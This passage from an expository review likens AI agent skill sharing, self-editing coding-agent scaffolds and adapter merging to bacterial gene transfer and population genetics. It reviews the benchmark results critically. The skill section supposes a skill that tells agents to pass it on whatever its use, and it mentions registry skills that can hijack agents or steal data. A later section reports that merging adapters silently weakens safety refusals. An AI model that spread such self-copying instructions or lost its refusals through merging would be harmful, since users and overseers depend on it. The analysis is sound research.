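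Other studies have found that copied skills can do harm. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills based on tasks they had completed. Skills based on whole tasks mostly made agents perform worse on other tasks than they did with no memory, while skills based on parts of tasks helped on average. A skill that helps its donor can also harm its recipient. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that strong models gained a lot from skills that gave weak models little benefit and sometimes made them worse. They suspect that strong models fill in steps the skill leaves out. Cooper's caution about moving mutations to a new genetic background also applies to skills.

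These experiments measured what happens when an agent uses a skill, not how skills spread through a population, so they support only part of the plasmid comparison. A skill could be more like a plasmid if it contained instructions for its own transfer. Models follow the text of a skill, so one line telling the agent to include the skill in everything it shares might be enough. The skill would then spread partly because it made agents share it, and it would not have to be useful to them.

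Under MELD's merge rule, a claim doesn't take up more space in shared memory when agents repeat it. When up to 128 agents all published the same 26 facts, the memory held 26 active claims, while a plain union would have held 26 for each agent. However, a false claim still has to get in only once to be shared with the other agents.

Public registries of skills contain useless and dangerous items. Huang and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found many redundant skills, as well as weaknesses that could let an attacker take control of an agent or steal data. One survey collected skills that its researchers had confirmed by testing to be malicious. Automated scanners seldom found a lower risk after developers changed a skill for security reasons. Most skills also received little maintenance, even though the study left out those with three or fewer recorded changes. An agent that had already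 copied a skill's text would not automatically receive a fix to the original, so a flawed version could keep spreading between agents.

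## Coding agents that learn from other branches

A coding agent can edit its own scaffold with the same tools it uses to edit other programs, and researchers have used this to improve agents automatically. An agent attempts test problems, reads the record of a failure and changes its own code, and the changed copy becomes a new agent. The language model stays frozen, so all the inherited differences between agents are in their scaffolds. Repeating this many times produces a family tree of agents, and several recent systems let agents on one branch use what agents on another branch have done.

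### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in 2025. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The newer system replaces the proof with a test on coding tasks.

The system keeps its working agents in an *archive*, including those that no longer score best. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the search can therefore return to an earlier design instead of always building on the latest agent.

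Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe one step of their own version, which they use as a baseline. The system picks one agent as the parent and gathers four kinds of record about it:

- the *patches*, or sets of code changes, that produced its present scaffold
- its attempted solution to a randomly chosen task that it failed
- the log of that attempt, including every tool it used
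- the test result

A language model reads these records and proposes a change to the agent's workflow, tools or prompts. The agent then writes the patch, and the system applies it to a copy of the agent. If the copy runs and can do basic coding, it joins the archive.

Each agent has one parent, like a bacterium after cell division, and learns only from its own lineage. Under the Fisher-Muller effect, exchange between branches should help.

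A later system, the *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, changes how the search picks a parent, but its branches still exchange nothing. An agent with a good score may have poor descendants, so the system judges each agent by the results of the whole branch descended from it.

### Two parents and a shared pool of records

Weng and colleagues' system, Group-Evolving Agents, picks two parents at a time. It scores each agent in the archive on its performance and its *novelty*, meaning how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets that the most similar agents solve. Let z_i be a list with a one for each task that agent i solved and a zero for each that it failed. The distance between two agents is

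d(i, j) = 1 − (z_i · z_j) / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_j‖)

The top of the fraction is the number of tasks that both agents solved. The bottom is the square root of the number that i solved multiplied by the number that j solved. If two agents each solved six tasks and have three in common, their distance is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours, and its score is

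score(i) = α_i √nov(i)

where α_i is its performance. The two agents with the highest scores become parents. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that solves only 50% but has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks higher.

The square root limits the influence of novelty, so doubling an agent's novelty raises its score by 41%, while doubling its performance doubles the score. But if four other agents solve exactly the same tasks as the best agent, its novelty is zero and so is its score. The formula also counts differences due to luck as novelty. Two identical agents that each solve a random half of the tasks would be about 0.5 apart. And because it scores agents one by one, it does not measure whether the two winners complement each other.

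The system then pools the four kinds of record from both parents and shows all of them to each parent. Each parent writes a patch for its own code, so two parents produce two children. Each child has one parent's code plus a change that may draw on the other parent's records. Those records include past patches, so an agent can copy one of the other parent's tools almost word for word, write its own version or ignore it.

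The constraints of reproduction and lineage apply fully only to a strictly clonal population, and bacteria escape them by taking up genes from other cells. A child agent with one parent's code and a tool from elsewhere is closer to a bacterium after conjugation than to the offspring of two animals. Weng and colleagues, however, present the sharing of experience between agents as a break with biology because it is free of those constraints.

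### Results and what they measure

The researchers compared the two systems on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Group-Evolving Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot | 38.2% | 68.3% | 88.3% |

Each system created 60 agents for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot. The baseline ran for twice as many rounds because it made only one agent per round. Both switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same point.

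The SWE-bench figures may come from different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score fits 34 out of 60 tasks but no whole number out of 500, and the 71.0% score fits 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The researchers tested promising agents on 10 tasks and then 50 more, and only the top two on all 500. The Polyglot scores fit 53 and 41 out of 60, which would include the ten exercises the agents had evolved on.

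Weng and colleagues also compare their best agents with human-designed agents, which scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0% on Polyglot. The human-designed agents ran on GPT-5 rather than Claude, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Each full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000, and the researchers report one result per method without estimating how much results vary between runs.

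### How the search reused early discoveries

To explain the gain, Weng and colleagues tracked nine useful tool-level changes through both populations. The best agent in the baseline had five of them. The other four appeared in its population, one as early as the ninth round, but only on branches that did not lead to the best agent. The best agent from the new system had eight, and five of those came from different parents.

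The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents with sharing and 9 without. This difference partly follows from the method, since an agent that reads two sets of records at each step collects more contributors even if it ignores one set. The counts for the top five agents together are more informative, at 18 with sharing and 16 without. The two populations therefore used about as many ancestors overall, but sharing combined nearly all of their contributions in a single agent, as recombination should, instead of leaving them spread over five.

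Much of the improvement may still have come through ordinary descent. The three best agents in the sharing population all have the same three patches, which account for about 70% of the gain credited to the best agent's patches. The researchers' list does not show whether the three agents inherited these patches from a common ancestor or copied them from one another.

### Repairing a broken agent

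In another experiment, the researchers put a bug into the scaffold of a randomly chosen agent and paired it with a working agent from its original parent group. In five trials with sharing, the damaged agent fixed itself in one or two rounds, an average of 1.4. In five trials without sharing, it needed four to six rounds, an average of 5.0.

This resembles the repair theory of bacterial transformation, and it is the paper's clearest evidence that information from another agent helps. However, the partner had a working version of the broken code, and restoring a lost function is easier than combining two new ones. A developer could do the same by reverting to the version before the bug, so the result is weak evidence that sharing helps agents discover anything.

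### Hybridization in the Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, started from the Huxley system and changed the records that an agent sees when it edits itself. Their system has three ways of making a new agent, which they call operators:

- *Clonal mutation* shows the agent one task that it failed. The Darwin and Huxley systems use only this kind of edit.
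- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows the agent its own records of two tasks, at least one of which it failed, so that it can look for a weakness behind both. In biology, a reaction norm is the way the traits of a single genotype vary with the environment.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows the agent its own record of a task beside another agent's record of the same task.

When all three are possible, the system chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time.

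Hybridization works as follows:

1. The search picks a promising agent.
2. The system finds a second agent that has attempted one of the same tasks, where at least one of the two failed.
3. If only one failed, that one becomes the recipient, even if the search had originally picked the other. If both failed, the recipient is the one with the better overall results.
4. The recipient reads both records, works out what the other agent did differently, and edits its own code.
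5. The edited copy joins the archive as a child of the recipient. The donor does not change.

The recipient writes its own code, and the system does not splice in any of the donor's. In the invoice example, the sales copy would read the log from a morning when the accounts copy stopped a payment to a forged account, then write its own checking rule. In Group-Evolving Agents, the sales copy would also see the patch that added the accounts copy's rule.

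The exchange is one-way, like conjugation, except that success on a task decides which agent is the donor when only one has solved it.

Liu and colleagues trace one transfer through the archive. Agents 1 and 2 both failed a JavaScript exercise called *queen-attack*. Agent 6, a descendant of agent 2, was the first on its branch to solve it. It had begun reading the tests before writing any code and matching their function names, expected values and error messages exactly. Agent 8, further along the same branch, kept this habit and also solved the exercise. A separate branch that began with agent 3 was still failing. The system used agent 8 as the donor for this branch, and the resulting child, agent 15, solved the exercise.

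Hybridization depends on agents having attempted the same tasks. The system can favour tasks that some agent has already failed, which would create more overlap, but in the reported experiments those tasks had the same weight as any other. Liu and colleagues note that the system may behave like its predecessors while the archive is small, because there is little to compare.

### Which operator produced the gain?

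The researchers ran the Mendel and Huxley systems with the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 50.8%. They also ran Mendel without each of its new operators in turn, which gives four combinations. The percentages fit a set of 59 exercises, although the researchers describe it as 60. The last column gives the corresponding counts.

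| Operators available | Polyglot score | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation only (Huxley) | 77.9% | 46 |
| Clonal and reaction-norm mutation | 74.6% | 44 |
| Clonal mutation and hybridization | 79.7% | 47 |
| All three (Mendel) | 93.2% | 55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hybridization is the more important of the two new operators, because removing it from the full system causes the larger drop, from 93.2% to 74.6%. Comparisons with the Huxley system, which had neither operator, make this harder to accept. Adding only hybridization to that system gained one exercise, and adding only reaction-norm mutation lost two, yet adding both gained nine. The two operators may reinforce each other, for example if one finds useful habits and the other spreads them, or the full system may have scored well by chance.

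The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs, so they don't know how much results vary between runs. Choosing the final agent also adds chance. At the end of a run, the archive holds two dozen agents, most of them tested on only a few tasks, and the researchers choose one with a high success rate and a reasonable number of tests. In the run without hybridization, the chosen agent had an estimated success rate of 88% after 16 tests but scored 74.6% on the full set, and the archive may have held a better one.

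The difference on SWE-bench Verified is much smaller. On a 60-task subset, the starting agent solved 41 tasks (68.3%), the Huxley system's agent 44 (73.3%) and the Mendel system's agent 47 (78.3%). A gap of three tasks could easily be due to chance. With another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was one task, 25 against 24.

Flaws in the benchmark make small gaps even harder to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark as flawed. The audit's figure amounts to about 82 faulty problems out of 500, and a 60-task subset with the same proportion would contain about ten. These flaws affect both sides of each comparison, so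 they cast less doubt on a large gap than on a gap of three tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested the final Polyglot scaffolds on other benchmarks without further changes. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems, the Mendel scaffold solved 16 and the Huxley scaffold 8. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, the Mendel scaffold solved 33 and the Huxley scaffold 26. This is good evidence that the Mendel scaffold is better and that its advantage is not specific to Polyglot. But these tests used the same two scaffolds, so they don't show that the Mendel method would produce the better one again in a second run.

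### Synchronizing eight searches

An experiment at NVIDIA compared isolated and connected lineages more directly, though these were lineages of programs that agents wrote rather than of the agents themselves. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly improves *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips, starting each time from the last improved version. The agent can also combine optimizations from several of its earlier kernels, but normally all of these come from its own lineage.

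In one condition, eight such searches ran in isolation. In the other, eight searches synchronized their collections every four hours, so that each could see the other seven's kernels and measurements. Both conditions ran for 32 hours, with up to 256 hours of chip time per task. The table gives the best kernel's running time, in microseconds, on three tasks that involve attention, the central operation in most language models.

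| Task | Best of eight isolated searches | Eight synchronized searches | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA decode | 15.54 | 14.65 | 5.7% |
| MLA decode | 20.58 | 17.98 | 12.6% |
| MLA prefill | 32.90 | 31.57 | 4.0% |

The test is demanding because it compares the synchronized searches with the best isolated search rather than the average. The synchronized searches did better on all three tasks, but this would happen about one time in eight even if sharing had no effect. Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary.

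Synchronizing could also help without combining anything. After each exchange, searches that were behind could drop their own kernels and continue from the best one, so all eight would work on the most promising line. This would be like the firm replacing its other assistants with copies of the best performer, except that the searches would then compete to improve the shared kernel.

Another possibility is that a new kernel restarts a stalled search. In a separate 24-hour experiment, Chen and colleagues switched off the part of their system that detects stalled searches and suggests new directions. The kernel for GQA decode then took 34.57 microseconds instead of 18.39. That effect is far larger than the effect of sharing, so even occasional restarts could account for the gain from synchronizing. To test for recombination, the researchers would need to show that the winning kernels combine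 optimizations from different searches, or add a condition in which each search receives only the best kernel.

### Recombination or better evidence?

An agent that sees another agent's work could improve for two different reasons. It might acquire something useful that the other lineage developed, which would be recombination. Or the comparison might help it see what is wrong with its own code, as a student might by looking at a classmate's correct answer.

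Liu and colleagues' own theory is about better evidence. Their model treats a scaffold as a list of L parts, each right or wrong, and a task as a test that needs k particular parts to be right. When an agent fails, it knows only that at least one of the k parts is wrong. If c of them are wrong, and it picks one at random and repairs a faulty part with probability s, its chance of making a useful repair is

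p = s × c / k

A successful record from another agent lets it rule out some of the parts that are not at fault. If h of those remain under suspicion, the chance rises to

p = s × c / (c + h)

With five parts and one fault, an agent that sees only its own failure has an s/5 chance of success. If comparison with the donor leaves only the faulty part and one working part as candidates, the chance rises to s/2. In this model, nothing passes from the donor to the recipient, and the donor's success only narrows the search.

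An agent could get the same benefit from its own records. If two failures have the same cause, the faulty part is one that both tasks need. In the researchers' simulations, with 100 parts and five per task, two such tasks would share only about 1.16 parts on average, so the agent's chance of a useful repair would be at least 0.86s. The model therefore predicts that reaction-norm mutation, which needs no second lineage, can do at least as well as hybridization. But in the experiment, adding reaction-norm mutation alone did not help.

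In the simulations, the researchers chose how much comparing records improves repairs, setting the success rate at between 1 and 2 times that of clonal mutation. When they set the multiplier to 1, the Mendel system did no better than the Huxley system. The simulations therefore show that better diagnosis would speed up the search, but evidence that hybridization improves diagnosis has to come from the coding experiments.

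The ancestry of the best Polyglot agent also suggests that the gains came from evidence rather than recombination. That agent, number 16, descends from the starting agent through agents 2 and 9. Of these, only agent 2 came from hybridization, and its new instructions told it to read the existing files and tests before writing code. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, the starting agent's only possible partner was agent 1, its own child. These two parents had hardly diverged, so there was almost nothing to recombine.

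Reaction-norm mutation produced the other two steps. Agent 9 began by extracting the exact names and error messages from the test files into a plan, and agent 16 added a loop that runs the tests and repairs the code up to five times. Agent 8 passed a very similar planning habit to another branch by hybridization, but agent 9 developed its version from agent 2's records. Hybridization may have spread the habit sooner, but evidently it wasn't needed for the habit to arise.

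The case for recombination is stronger in Group-Evolving Agents. Agents there can read each other's patches, and the best one had tools that began with several different parents. But the experiment changed both the amount of evidence behind each edit and its source. Each edit drew on the records of two agents, which gave it two failures and two histories of changes, while each edit in the baseline had one of each. A baseline that showed an agent two of its own failures would have separated the effect of more evidence from the effect of evidence from another lineage.

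*The View from Nowhere* (2026), a follow-up, measures the gap between the tasks that at least one agent in a population can solve and those that its best single agent can solve. Its method bases each edit on patterns of success, failure and past changes across the whole population. On SWE-bench, the gap shrank by 30% and the method used 36% fewer tokens than Group-Evolving Agents. On Polyglot, the gap almost disappeared and the method used 59% fewer tokens. This suggests that an agent can benefit from other branches without the system choosing two parents to exchange records. But the method also uses past changes, so it could also work by copying useful tools.

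The gap is an imperfect measure of what recombination could achieve. If agent A solves tasks 1 to 3 and agent B solves tasks 3 to 5, an agent with the skills of both might solve all five. But sixty identical agents, each with an even chance of solving any task, would together solve nearly all of them, while the best one might solve little more than half. The gap would be large even though the agents had no differences in skill to combine.

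It is also unclear whether an agent that learns a donor's habit by watching it counts as a hybrid. The useful habits of two lineages end up in one agent, as they would after recombination, but the recipient writes the code itself, so its version does not descend from the donor's. Writing its own version could be an advantage, since the recipient can fit the habit to its own scaffold, and Cooper's caution about moving a mutation to a new genetic background would matter less. But the benefit then depends more on how well the model can diagnose a failure. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-Coder-Next gained less from their method because it reasons less well, even though it is a larger model that specialises in coding.

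Copying code directly would make the two explanations easier to tell apart, because researchers could check whether a particular patch had been copied. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, a system that uses "same-parent integration". The name suggests that it combines changes to copies of one parent, as a three-way merge does. The paper leaves combining this method with an archive of separate lineages to future work.

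An experiment with four conditions could separate the explanations. Depending on the condition, an agent would see two of its own failures, another agent's record of a task without its patches, another agent's patches without the record, or both the record and the patches. If the first two conditions did as well as the last, better evidence would be enough to explain the gain. If only the conditions with patches did well, the agents would probably be benefiting from one another's code. At Weng and colleagues' prices, five runs of each condition would cost about $30,000 on Polyglot and about $260,000 on SWE-bench.

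## Merging the trained weights of specialised models

When agents merge memory files or copy each other's code, the underlying language model stays the same. Some agents also have their own adapter, and merging two adapters means doing arithmetic on their weights. In a September 2026 preprint, Gilestro, of the life sciences department at Imperial College London, applies population genetics to merging adapters and small neural networks, but not memories or scaffolds. He is the only author, and Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction. The code and results are public. His results would apply to the invoice assistants only if the firm trained each copy's weights on that copy's own work.

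### Averaging and routing

A language model's weights fill large grids of numbers, or matrices. Most adapters use a method called *LoRA*, which freezes each matrix and learns a correction to it as the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

W₀ is the frozen matrix, B and A are the trained ones, α is a fixed scale, and r is the width of the thin matrices. Gilestro uses r = 16, so the adapter for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has 32,000 trained numbers instead of a million.

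A specialist's *task vector*, written τ, is the list of all the changes that training made to the base model θ₀. *Weight averaging* adds the mean of the specialists' task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

The frozen base is like the merge base in a three-way merge, because each task vector records what one specialist changed. But a three-way merge keeps a change that only one side made, while averaging the task vectors shrinks it. If one of three specialists raised a weight by 0.06 and the others left it alone, the merged weight rises by only 0.02.

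*TIES* is a common variant that tries to resolve conflicts between the specialists' changes. It drops each specialist's smallest changes, then picks the direction with the larger total for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. If three specialists changed a weight by +0.06, −0.02 and −0.01, the plain average is +0.01, while TIES discards the two negative changes and keeps the +0.06.

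*Routing* keeps the adapters separate and sends each question to the one trained for it. No single set of weights has all the skills, so the result is a chimera, like a fused sea squirt colony.

### Blending inheritance

In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised an objection to Darwin's theory. If offspring are an average of their parents, a rare useful variant loses half its strength every time its carrier mates with an ordinary individual. After five crosses it has 1/32 of its original effect, so selection can hardly favour it. The usual answer, from Mendel's work, is that genes are passed on intact or not at all. In 2004 Michael Bulmer showed that Jenkin's objection fails even under blending if the same mutation keeps recurring.

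Gilestro argues that averaging models brings back blending. His mathematical model treats a learner's knowledge as a list of items, each with a frequency in the learner's output. A child learns from a sample of its parents' output, and any item missing from the sample is lost.

Suppose only one of four parents has a certain skill, which appears in one in 1,000 of its outputs, and the child sees 100 samples. The table shows the chance that the samples include the skill at least once, and the chance if the skill appeared in one in ten outputs instead.

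| Source of the child's samples | Rare skill | Common skill |
|---|---|---|
| One parent, chosen at random | 2.4% | 25% |
| The average of all four parents | 2.5% | 92% |
| The parent that has the skill | 9.5% | nearly 100% |

For the rare skill, averaging is no better than picking a parent at random. Averaging guarantees that the skill is in the mixture, but at a quarter of its former frequency, and the two effects cancel. Gilestro proves that this holds for any number of parents, provided the skill is so rare that even a sample from a parent that has it seldom contains more than one copy. For common skills, averaging is safer. Taking each skill from the parent that has it works best in both cases, but this requires checking which parent that is.

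The proof is about averaging outputs. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so the result applies to weight averaging only by analogy, though both kinds of averaging divide by N.

The same model shows what happens to a line with a single parent in each generation. Rare skills disappear by chance, as rare surnames do in a small village. Adding some real data to each generation's training sample slows the loss. If the real samples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that the line eventually retains is about

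2m / (2m + 1)

where m is the number of real samples per generation. Diversity here means the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. One real sample preserves two-thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Particular rare skills need far more. If a skill appears in one real example in 10,000, a generation needs about 10,000 real examples for a 63% chance of including it even once.

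Trained networks followed the same pattern, though the numbers differed. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new generation only on images produced by the previous one. After fifteen generations, it produced only one kind. When about 10% of the training images in each generation were real digits, it still produced all thirty.

### Merging three specialists

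To test merging in language models, Gilestro trained three adapters on the same frozen base, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. A program marked every answer right or wrong. He then compared the specialists with their merges on all three types of question.

On easier questions the merged models beat the best specialist, which fits the Fisher-Muller effect. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, they scored 0.65 against 0.59 over five training runs with different random seeds. With 7 billion weights, they scored 0.87 against 0.81 over three runs. With SmolLM2, a base model from a different laboratory, they scored 0.66 against 0.61.

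A specialist that has practised only one of three families is fairly easy to beat on overall score, so the score on the weakest family is a more demanding measure. With SmolLM2, the merged model scored 0.32 on its weakest family, compared with 0.13 for the best specialist. At 0.5 billion weights, only the merged models were competent on all three families. The overall gain at that size was statistically clear for TIES (p = 0.006) but not for plain averaging (p = 0.09), although the two merges did not differ reliably from each other.

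On deliberately hard questions, the average of the 7-billion-weight models scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. It improved on the weakest family but lost as much elsewhere. Routing scored 0.50 and won in all three runs. With SmolLM2, the gap between routing and averaging was wider: routing scored 0.33 and averaging 0.17. The SmolLM2 average also did worse than the best specialist every time.

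Gilestro explains the difference by *headroom*, the gap between the average's score and what the specialists could score if every question reached the right one. On the easier questions, the 7-billion-weight average already had perfect scores on two families, so there was little headroom. But his router always picks the right specialist by design, so headroom is the same quantity as routing's advantage and can't independently explain it. A real router would sometimes choose wrongly, and a question that needed two skills at once would reach only one specialist.

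He also tried making many merges with different mixing proportions and keeping the one that scored best on separate validation questions, much as a breeder raises many offspring and keeps the best. In every run on the hard tasks, this beat a mixture fixed in advance, including one run where the fixed mixture failed badly.

### Six generations of merging

The specialists merged once. To test repeated merging, Gilestro started three lineages from one frozen model with 1.5 billion weights. In each of six generations, every lineage learned one new skill from a public dataset, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. Each child continued training its parent's adapter on 300 new examples, plus 150 from skills its lineage had already learned, so that it wouldn't forget them.

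The three lineages studied the same six skills in different orders. After two generations, each had two skills that the others lacked, but by the sixth, all three had the same skills. The table gives the final average accuracy across all six skills over three training runs.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
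| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with one's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge with another lineage scored about as well as lineages that never merged, but their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Untaught skills do not fully explain the drop, because these lineages scored 0.24 even on the skills they had been taught, while lineages that never merged or merged by choice stayed near 0.78.

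Optional merging scored higher than never merging at the start, 0.68 against 0.60, but later lost its lead. It never beat the ordinary alternative, a single model that learned all six skills in turn and scored 0.80. Gilestro interprets this to mean that merging sped up learning but didn't raise the final score. Every lineage would have learned every skill without merging, and they all reached the limit of what one adapter could hold.

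He used several controls to find out why obligatory merging collapsed and optional merging did not:

- *Old examples.* When lineages generated their own practice examples of old skills instead of using verified ones, obligatory merging still collapsed, to 0.31. The choice of practice material was not the cause.
- *Choosing good partners.* Lineages with a choice refused 44% of merges at first and all of them by the end. A fixed rule that stopped merging after generation 2 did equally well, so their success came from stopping early and not from judging each merge.
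- *Having something to offer.* In another schedule, all lineages began with the same skill, differed most in the third generation and ended with the same set. Refusals still rose steadily, from 44% to 89%. They followed the number of generations, not how much the partner could add.
- *Clashing answer formats.* Two of the skills required different formats for a two-way choice, "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other. Gilestro taught this pair in the first two generations in one schedule and in the last two in another. Obligatory merging collapsed in both, ending at 0.28 and 0.39. When the pair came last, the collapse began in generation 4, before either skill had arrived.

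The experiment cannot separate the two remaining explanations, an adapter's training age and the number of skills it holds, because they always rise together. Gilestro still maintains that conflicting conventions determine how much damage each merge does, while something that grows with the generations determines when lineages stop recovering. The controls support his claim about timing but fit poorly with his claim about damage, since in one schedule merging failed among four skills he had classed as compatible.

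Dilution might account for part of the damage. The merging procedure chose among mixtures of 50:50, 30:70 and 70:30, so even the mildest merge reduced any change that the partner lacked to 70% of its strength, and practice on old examples had to restore the rest. Dilution would also explain why merging with an ancestor did worse than not merging. The ancestor shares all of its descendant's conventions but lacks its three newest skills, so each merge weakens those skills.

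Lineages in these runs never died out or multiplied, so there was no natural selection among them. In another experiment, Gilestro replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation. This raised average accuracy early on, but final accuracy was still slightly higher with no merging than with optional merging (0.804 against 0.793). All these results come from three runs with one small base model. A test in which lineages had to discover skills for themselves would be fairer to merging, because a lineage that failed to find a skill could get it only from another lineage.

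### Conflicting conventions

In biology's standard account, two populations become unable to interbreed because each accumulates changes that are harmless among its own genes, but some of these changes are harmful when combined with the other population's. Gilestro asked whether models trained apart for long enough become incompatible in the same way.

He first had to rule out a trivial cause, the numbering of the hidden units. These units have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same thing with their units numbered differently, and averaging the networks then mixes unrelated units. In small image classifiers trained on the same task from different starting points, renumbering and rescaling the units to match before averaging reduced the loss from 0.04 to 0.001.

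He then trained pairs of networks to give different labels to the same images. The averaged network's error rate was about 50 percentage points higher than its parents', and matching the units barely reduced the gap (0.502 before, 0.497 after). As he raised the share of classes with conflicting labels, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

Divergence without conflict had no such effect. In one experiment, each network learned the classes that the other lacked and forgot the rest, so each scored about 0.50 alone. Averaging their weights produced a network that scored 0.955, even after the two had trained separately for 6.4 times as long as the original training.

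Gilestro found a similar result in language models after teaching two specialists opposite conventions for an ambiguous request to sort a list, one ascending and the other descending. Each specialist scored 0.23 to 0.25 under its own convention, while the merged model scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in the three runs. Specialists with unrelated skills merged without harm, and training them for twelve passes through the data instead of one raised the merged model's score from 0.76 to 0.95.

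*CABS+* (2026), a study of a different merging method, found that as the specialists trained longer, merged accuracy rose from 80.11% after one pass to a peak, then fell slightly to 80.45% after ten. The paper attributes the fall to overtrained specialists fitting their own task too closely. Neither study found the abrupt failure that conflicting labels cause.

Conflict is so damaging because a single model gives one answer to a given question. If the sales copy's adapter has learned to read 04/05 as 4 May and the accounts copy's has learned to read it as April 5, the merged assistant must be wrong by at least one copy's standard, however well it was trained. Memory files can hold both readings and mark them as a conflict, as StateFuse does, but averaged weights have no place to record that the parents disagreed.

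The parallel with species is therefore only partial. Gilestro produced incompatibility by teaching contradictory answers, but failed to produce it from changes that were harmless separately. His six-generation collapse may be an exception, since in one schedule it began without any conflict he had identified.

### Predicting a bad merge

If conflict between the parent models makes a merged model worse, asking both parents the same questions should reveal the conflict before merging. Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialists, three under each of 13 training conditions. Some pairs had learned contradictory conventions, some had trained longer on unrelated tasks, and some had seen the same questions and agreed about them. For each pair, he measured how much worse the merged model performed than using the parent trained on each task.

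The share of questions on which the parents disagreed predicted this loss with a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering. Counting only confident disagreements was barely better, at 0.46. When he held out each condition in turn and predicted it from the others, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.40. This is useful but modest, and with so few pairs the differences between predictors were not individually significant.

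At first, similarity between the parents' weight changes looked like a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. But in those early pairs, the only parents trained on the same questions had conflicting answers. Training on the same questions makes weight changes similar whether or not the answers agree. When Gilestro added pairs that shared questions without conflicting answers, the correlation dropped to 0.03. Earlier studies of merge prediction may have the same flaw, and he knows of none that checked for it.

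Independent research also supports comparing what models do rather than comparing their weights. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) started from eight base models, trained a specialist from each one for each of eight language tasks, and merged each base model's eight specialists with five methods. Excluding one unstable method, the merged models lost on average 13% to 34% of the specialists' accuracy. The loss depended very strongly on the choice of task but not detectably on the merging method.

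In a separate test with 28 pairs of models, none of four measures of conflict between weights significantly predicted the loss. The distance between the models' *hidden states*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, significantly predicted it for four of the five methods. Cao and colleagues explain this geometrically. If two specialists' hidden states for the same input are Δ apart, the best compromise is the midpoint, Δ/2 from each, so no merge can bring the larger of the two squared errors below Δ²/4.

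One of their tasks, WNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, so guessing should be right about half the time. The specialist with 14 billion weights scored 84.5%, but three of the five merges scored 12.7% and another scored 11.3%. A model that had forgotten the task would score close to 50%, so these low scores suggest that the merged models were answering in reverse, as they might if another task used the opposite labels.

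Hidden-state distance also helped Cao and colleagues choose what to merge. In one group of eight tasks, the worst-affected task lost 70.8% of its performance. When they replaced the incompatible task, the worst loss fell to 17.8% with one alternative and 19.1% with another.

*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing *gradients*, which describe how each model's weights would need to change to fit some data better. Gradient-based measures accounted for most of the predictive power, and distances and angles between weight changes added little. But the best predictor may depend on the merging method. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the useful measures for different methods overlap by only 46.7%.

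Unnoticed merge failures could matter most for safety. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) describes merging an adapter that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests with one that improves its mathematics. The two sets of weight changes are almost unrelated, so the merge looks safe when only the weights are compared. But both adapters affect the same internal activity on instruction-style prompts, and merging them weakens the refusals. An average over all tasks could hide the loss. The paper's method detects the conflict and routes questions to the safety adapter instead of merging it. A firm that merged its assistants' adapters would need to test each one's refusals as well as its abilities.

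### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Gilestro's specialists learned from example answers, but developers increasingly train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (ACL, 2026), Yuan, Shi and colleagues argue that standard merging works poorly for such agents.

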